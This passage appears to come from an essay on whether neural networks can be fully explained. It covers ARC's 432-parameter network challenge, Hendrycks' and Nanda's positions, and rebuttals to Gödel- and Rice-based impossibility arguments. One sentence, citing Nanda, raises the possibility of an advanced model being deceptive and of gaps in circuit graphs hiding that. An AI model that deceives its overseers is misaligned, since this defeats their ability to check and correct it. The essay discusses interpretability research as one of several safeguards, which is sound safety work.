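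The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One neuron, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way. The researchers used the same idea to design their own 22-neuron network, which was right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design, so the design doesn't show how the trained network does the task.

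ARC has challenged others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as ordinary testing does with the same computation. Testing on 10,000 lists gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would consider matching that precision a major breakthrough.

This is a demanding standard, and it isn't the only reasonable one. Someone who knows what those five neurons do can predict how the network will react to some changes, even without estimating its accuracy. ARC acknowledges that its broader approach may not count as interpretability, since it wants algorithms that produce such estimates, whether or not a person can follow them. Still, language models can easily do this network's task, so it is hard to see how anyone could fully explain one without first being able to explain networks like this.

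### Is complete understanding a realistic goal?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that an explanation probably can't be both complete and simpler than the network. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks argues that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been much smaller and more efficient. Researchers can shorten an explanation by describing only the model's main features, but they then lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

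The point about unusual cases is strong, and the one-in-a-million example supports it. The comparison with a paragraph is weaker, because engineers understand operating systems by looking up one part at a time, even though nobody can hold a whole one in mind. A short description also doesn't imply an efficient model, since a training script may be short but take far longer to run than the network it produces. Hendrycks prefers to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model's behaviour. That may be more useful in practice, but broad patterns also leave out unusual cases.

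Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a more moderate position in 2025, arguing that interpretability is unlikely to become reliable enough to show that an advanced model isn't deceptive, but that imperfect methods are still useful as one safeguard among several. This view fits the evidence well. Experiments have confirmed predictions made with circuit tracing, but its graphs have gaps that could hide something important.

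ARC's researchers still think a full explanation is worth pursuing. They believe the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Earlier researchers had some success with networks that perform modular addition or check whether brackets match. ARC presents its collection as a way either to make progress or to learn how large the problem is. So far the collection has mostly helped show how large the problem is, but failing to explain one network with 432 parameters doesn't show that nobody can explain it.

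### Arguments that claim too much

Some pessimists go further and argue that a complete explanation is impossible. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules, and therefore an expert system, the kind of hand-written program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such explanation exists.

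But history shows only that the expert systems people wrote were weaker. Their builders got the rules by interviewing experts, not by extracting them from a network that already worked. Michaud and colleagues' method did extract rules from networks, and it solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 couldn't. Those tasks were simple, but they show that what a network learns can be both useful and explainable.

Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a reason a language model can't fully explain itself. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't stop a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, programmers have written programs that print their own code.

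Other critics appeal to Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program. A fixed network that accepts texts up to a fixed length also has only finitely many inputs, so in principle we could check all of them, as Gross and colleagues did for their transformers. In practice this is hopeless for a language model. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts that are 1,000 tokens long. The obstacle is the cost of checking, which an explanation might reduce, and not the kind of impossibility that Rice proved. (Rice's theorem is more relevant to a model that can run indefinitely and write to unlimited external memory.)

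Even allowing texts of any length doesn't necessarily make the problem undecidable. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do, agree on every text up to a certain length, they agree on all longer texts too. So if an explanation were such a transformer, a finite check could show that it always matched the original. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an idealised class of transformers without this restriction, no algorithm can calculate the length up to which texts would need checking in a comparable test. With fixed precision an algorithm can, but that length may grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, so the check would again take far too much computation.
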